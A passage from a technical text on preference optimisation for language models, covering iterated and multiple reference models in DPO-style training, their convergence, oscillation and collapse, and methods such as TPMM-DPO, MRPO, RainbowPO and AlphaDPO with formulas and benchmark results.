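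Pan and colleagues tested whether the guide needs to have seen the pairs. They split UltraFeedback into halves and trained one guide on each, starting from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. On the first half, the guide trained on the same pairs raised the score from DPO's 11.6 to 13.9, and the other guide raised it to 12.9. The results lean towards using the same pairs, but on the second half all three scores were between 13.8 and 14.1, so neither guide gave much gain there.

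If the guide is a DPO model, the final policy's KL divergence from the SFT model is at most 2R′(1/β₁ + 1/β₂), a limit only slightly looser than the first run's. There is no such limit if the guide is a SimPO model, because the first run had no reference.

### When the last policy becomes the next reference

Developers can repeat the cycle indefinitely by sampling responses from the current policy, collecting preferences, and training the next policy against the current one. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out where this leads. They use IPO, which has a closed-form optimum for any pattern of preferences, including ones that violate the Bradley–Terry model. With β as the penalty weight (they use its inverse), each round gives

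π_next(y) ∝ π_now(y)^α × π_ref(y)^(1−α) × exp(w(y)/β).

Here π_ref is the original reference, and α sets how closely the reference follows the current policy. At α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and at α = 1 it is always the latest policy. The score w(y) is the average probability that people prefer y to a response from the sampling distribution, which draws a share λ of responses from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source.

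If the process converges, π_next equals π_now, and the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(w/(β(1 − α))). With the same scores w, α = 0.9 therefore gives the same final policy as a fixed reference with β ten times smaller. The formula breaks down at α = 1 because the update no longer depends on the original reference.

Chen and colleagues prove that the process settles from any starting policy if

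α + (λ/(2β)) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where P is the table of preference probabilities and the norm measures how far they are from even splits. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. It favours a reference with a strong tie to the original, a large β, and some responses from a fixed source.

Preferences that form a cycle can make the policy oscillate. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. When the policy favours A, most of the sampled responses are A, so C wins more comparisons and gains probability. Then B gains because it beats C, and then A again. In this example, if the policy supplies all the samples and both the original reference and the fixed source are uniform, the oscillation persists when

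α² + 0.03/β² > 1.

With a fixed reference, this happens only for β below about 0.17. With α = 0.9 it happens for β below about 0.40, and with α = 1 at every β.

Consistent preferences lead to collapse instead. Chen and colleagues consider preferences that follow a ranking and grow stronger as responses get further apart in it, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If α = 1, the policy eventually gives all its probability to the top response. If α is smaller, the policy keeps some variety, but less as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. A more varied original reference does not fundamentally prevent this. Developers may want collapse for a question with one correct answer, but it is a clear loss for open-ended requests.

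They tested these predictions on preference tables for four responses to a prompt, built from human ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. Of the tables they kept, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 had a consistent ranking. Over 3,000 repeated updates, larger values of α or λ/β produced stronger oscillations in the tables with cycles and lower entropy in the others. The cycles are partly an artefact of picking a rating criterion at random for each pair of responses. The simulation shows the direction of drift better than its speed, because it iterates the formula instead of training a language model and reaches the exact optimum in each round.

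Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, with β = 0.1. After each round, the policy generated new responses and a reward model ranked them. To imitate labelling errors, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a set share of pairs. They compared the usual procedure, in which the last policy becomes the next reference, with TPMM-DPO, which takes a weighted average of the parameters of the policies from all rounds so far. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's.

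| Swapped labels | Next reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Last policy | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| None | Merged policies | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | Last policy | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 10% | Merged policies | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | Last policy | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 30% | Merged policies | 53.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 |

Without label errors, ordinary iteration was still improving in round 3. With errors in 10% or 30% of pairs, it peaked in round 2 and then declined. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to each round building the previous round's mistakes into the reference. Merging avoided the decline, but it could not help when half the labels were wrong, because the data then contained no information.

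TPMM-DPO learns the merging weights by minimising a reference-free preference loss while the policies stay frozen. An entropy bonus keeps the weights from settling on one policy. With 10% label errors and no bonus, the weights settled on roughly one policy, and the score was 63.0. A plain average of the policies scored 63.7, and the learned mixture scored 68.4. Picking one good earlier policy therefore accounts for part of the gain over 59.7, and mixing accounts for more. These results come from one small model and an automated judge.

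Averaging parameters resembles the α in Chen and colleagues' model. If the policies are close together, averaging their parameters roughly averages their token log-probabilities, which ties the new reference to the older policies. That should slow the drift from the SFT model. But the penalty still measures distance from a reference that changes every round, so the total drift has no guaranteed limit unless the number of rounds is limited.

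### Several references at once

A developer with several suitable models can penalise distance from all of them:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β Σ_i α_i KL(π ‖ π_i), with positive weights α_i that add up to 1.

This looks harder than the usual problem but reduces to it exactly. Write the weighted sum of KL divergences as the average, over the policy's responses, of

Σ_i α_i [log π(y|x) − log π_i(y|x)] = log π(y|x) − log Π_i π_i(y|x)^α_i.

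The product on the right is the weighted geometric mean of the references. It does not add up to 1 over all responses, so divide it by its sum, F(x), and call the result π_geo. Then

Σ_i α_i KL(π ‖ π_i) = KL(π ‖ π_geo) − log F(x).

F(x) does not depend on the policy, so using several penalties is equivalent to using one penalty towards π_geo. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this identity and that the optimal policy is therefore π_geo exp(r/β)/Z.

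Suppose the references in the three-response example are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with equal weights. Their geometric means are 0.316, 0.300 and 0.316. Dividing these by their sum, 0.932, gives a π_geo of about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). At β = 1, the optimum is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), which lies between the optima for the separate references.

The calculation is even simpler in DPO because F(x) is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels from the reference margin. The margin of π_geo is therefore the weighted average of the individual references' margins, which a developer can compute from stored log-probabilities without building the combined model.

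A geometric mean gives a response little probability if any one reference gives it very little. For example, if one reference gives a harmful response a probability of 10⁻² and the other 10⁻¹⁰, the equally weighted geometric mean is 10⁻⁶ before rescaling, while the ordinary average is about 0.005. Combining references this way can therefore add caution, but π_geo also gives zero probability to any good response that one of them lacks. The opposite penalty, Σ_i α_i KL(π_i ‖ π), reduces to a penalty toward the ordinary average, which covers every response that at least one reference can produce.

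The guarantee for the geometric mean says how fast the learned policy approaches the optimum as the number of comparisons, n, grows. It assumes that the reward lies between 0 and a maximum R, that the true reward belongs to a finite set of N candidates, that π_geo satisfies local coverage with a constant C, and that the preference pairs come from π_geo. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's shortfall on reward minus KL penalty is then at most

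(C/β) × 128 e^(4R) R² × log(N/δ)/n.

The shortfall shrinks as 1/n, and the shortfall in average reward alone shrinks as 1/√n, but the constants are very large. With R = 1, β = 1, C = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound drops below 1, the full range of the reward, only after about 700,000 comparisons. Sampling the pairs from π_geo is also hard for a language model, because multiplying next-token probabilities and rescaling them at every token does not generally give the geometric mean over whole responses.

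Using a weighted sum of KL divergences from several references keeps more of the original guarantee than the other methods that change the reference. KL divergences are never negative, so if the weighted sum is at most D, the policy's divergence from each reference is at most D/α_i, where α_i is that reference's weight. With two weights of 0.5 and a total of 10, the policy is within 20 of both references.

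Le, Tran and colleagues, in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, presented at the 2025 AAAI conference, had earlier taken a different route. Their method, MRPO, maximises a lower bound on the same objective, which replaces the geometric mean with the weighted harmonic mean,

π̃(y|x) = 1 / Σ_i (α_i/π_i(y|x)).

For long responses, the harmonic mean of the references' probabilities is almost their minimum on a log scale. If two equally weighted references give a response log-probabilities of −190 and −200, the log of the harmonic mean is about −199.3.

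Models from different families can assign the same response log-probabilities that differ by hundreds, which made training unstable. Le and colleagues therefore clip the other references' log-probabilities to stay close to the starting model's, usually within about 5% either side. They also weight the references separately for each pair, giving more weight to whichever has the larger margin in either direction.

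Combining references from different model families worked only with clipping. On the hardest of three small preference datasets, a Llama 2 model trained with both Llama and Mistral as references ranked 45% of test pairs correctly without clipping and 61% with it. DPO with Llama as the only reference reached 54%, and the best result when the second reference was another version of the same Llama model was 56%. This qualifies Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a reference must resemble the model in training, since the dissimilar reference helped more here once clipping had removed the difference in scale.

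Ranking accuracy is weak evidence for better answers, because MRPO computes it from an implicit reward that includes the additional references. Le and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the MRPO and DPO models' answers to 300 prompts from each of two datasets. On prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, MRPO won 45.0% of comparisons and lost 31.3%. On AlpacaEval 2, it won 24.0% and lost 15.3%. Both leads are more than twice their standard error. With three references, MRPO scored about 1 point higher than DPO on average across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, for each of three starting models. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where the Mistral model scored 60.5% with MRPO and 53.7% with DPO.

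MRPO loses the exact guarantee because its clipping and pair-by-pair weights make a response's reference probability depend on the response it is paired with. The loss therefore does not correspond to any single reference distribution. The geometric mean with fixed weights avoids this, though it may need something like clipping when the models differ as much as Llama and Mistral.

### Reshaping the reference margin

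A developer can also keep the SFT model and change how much its margin counts. Giving the reference margin its own weight c turns the DPO loss into

−log σ(β × (policy margin − c × reference margin)).

At c = 1 this is ordinary DPO and at c = 0 it is the uniform loss. Multiplying a log-probability by c is the same as raising the probability to the power c, so the loss is exactly DPO with a reference proportional to π_ref^c. For c between 0 and 1, this is the geometric mean of the SFT model and a uniform reference. The corresponding RLHF objective is

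maximise E[r(x,y)] − cβ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − c)β H(π).

In the three-response example with c = 0.5 and β = 1, the optimum is about (0.13, 0.27, 0.60), which lies between the optima for DPO and the uniform reference.

A smaller c also gives more weight to pairs that the reference ranks the wrong way round. At β = 0.1 and c = 0.5, a pair with a reference margin of −40 starts with a weight of 0.88, and one with a margin of 40 starts with 0.12. As in Hybrid-DPO, misranked pairs influence training for longer, with the same risk of encouraging longer answers. The KL penalty keeps only a fraction c of its strength, and an entropy bonus replaces the rest. This bonus can reward drift when the policy samples its own responses. Unlike Hybrid-DPO, this loss still has a fixed reference and a closed-form optimum.

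*RainbowPO* uses a reference that combines the SFT model with SimPO's constant margin. The idea came from an experiment in which adding a constant margin to well-tuned DPO steadily lowered the score as the margin grew. The paper concludes that the constant in SimPO substitutes for a reference, so adding it to a loss that already has one brings no benefit. It represents the margin as a hypothetical "good policy", whose average log-probability per token is always higher for the chosen response by the same amount, and mixes this policy with the SFT model.

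Such a policy can exist when the data contain one pair per prompt, but not in general, for the same reason that no fixed reference can reproduce SimPO's constant margin. With single pairs, this reference encodes the labels in advance, so it keeps every pair's weight higher for longer. This may help training, but it no longer keeps the trained policy close to an available model.

The full RainbowPO recipe raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.92% to 51.66% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. The recipe combines the mixed reference with length normalisation, prompt-dependent weighting and tuned optimiser settings, so this gain does not isolate the effect of the mixed reference.

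AlphaDPO, by Wu and colleagues, makes the margin depend on the pair. It adds to SimPO's constant margin a term proportional to how much more the current policy favours the chosen response than the reference does. The implied reference therefore contains the current policy and changes at every step. The SFT model still influences training, but the original limit on KL divergence from it no longer applies.
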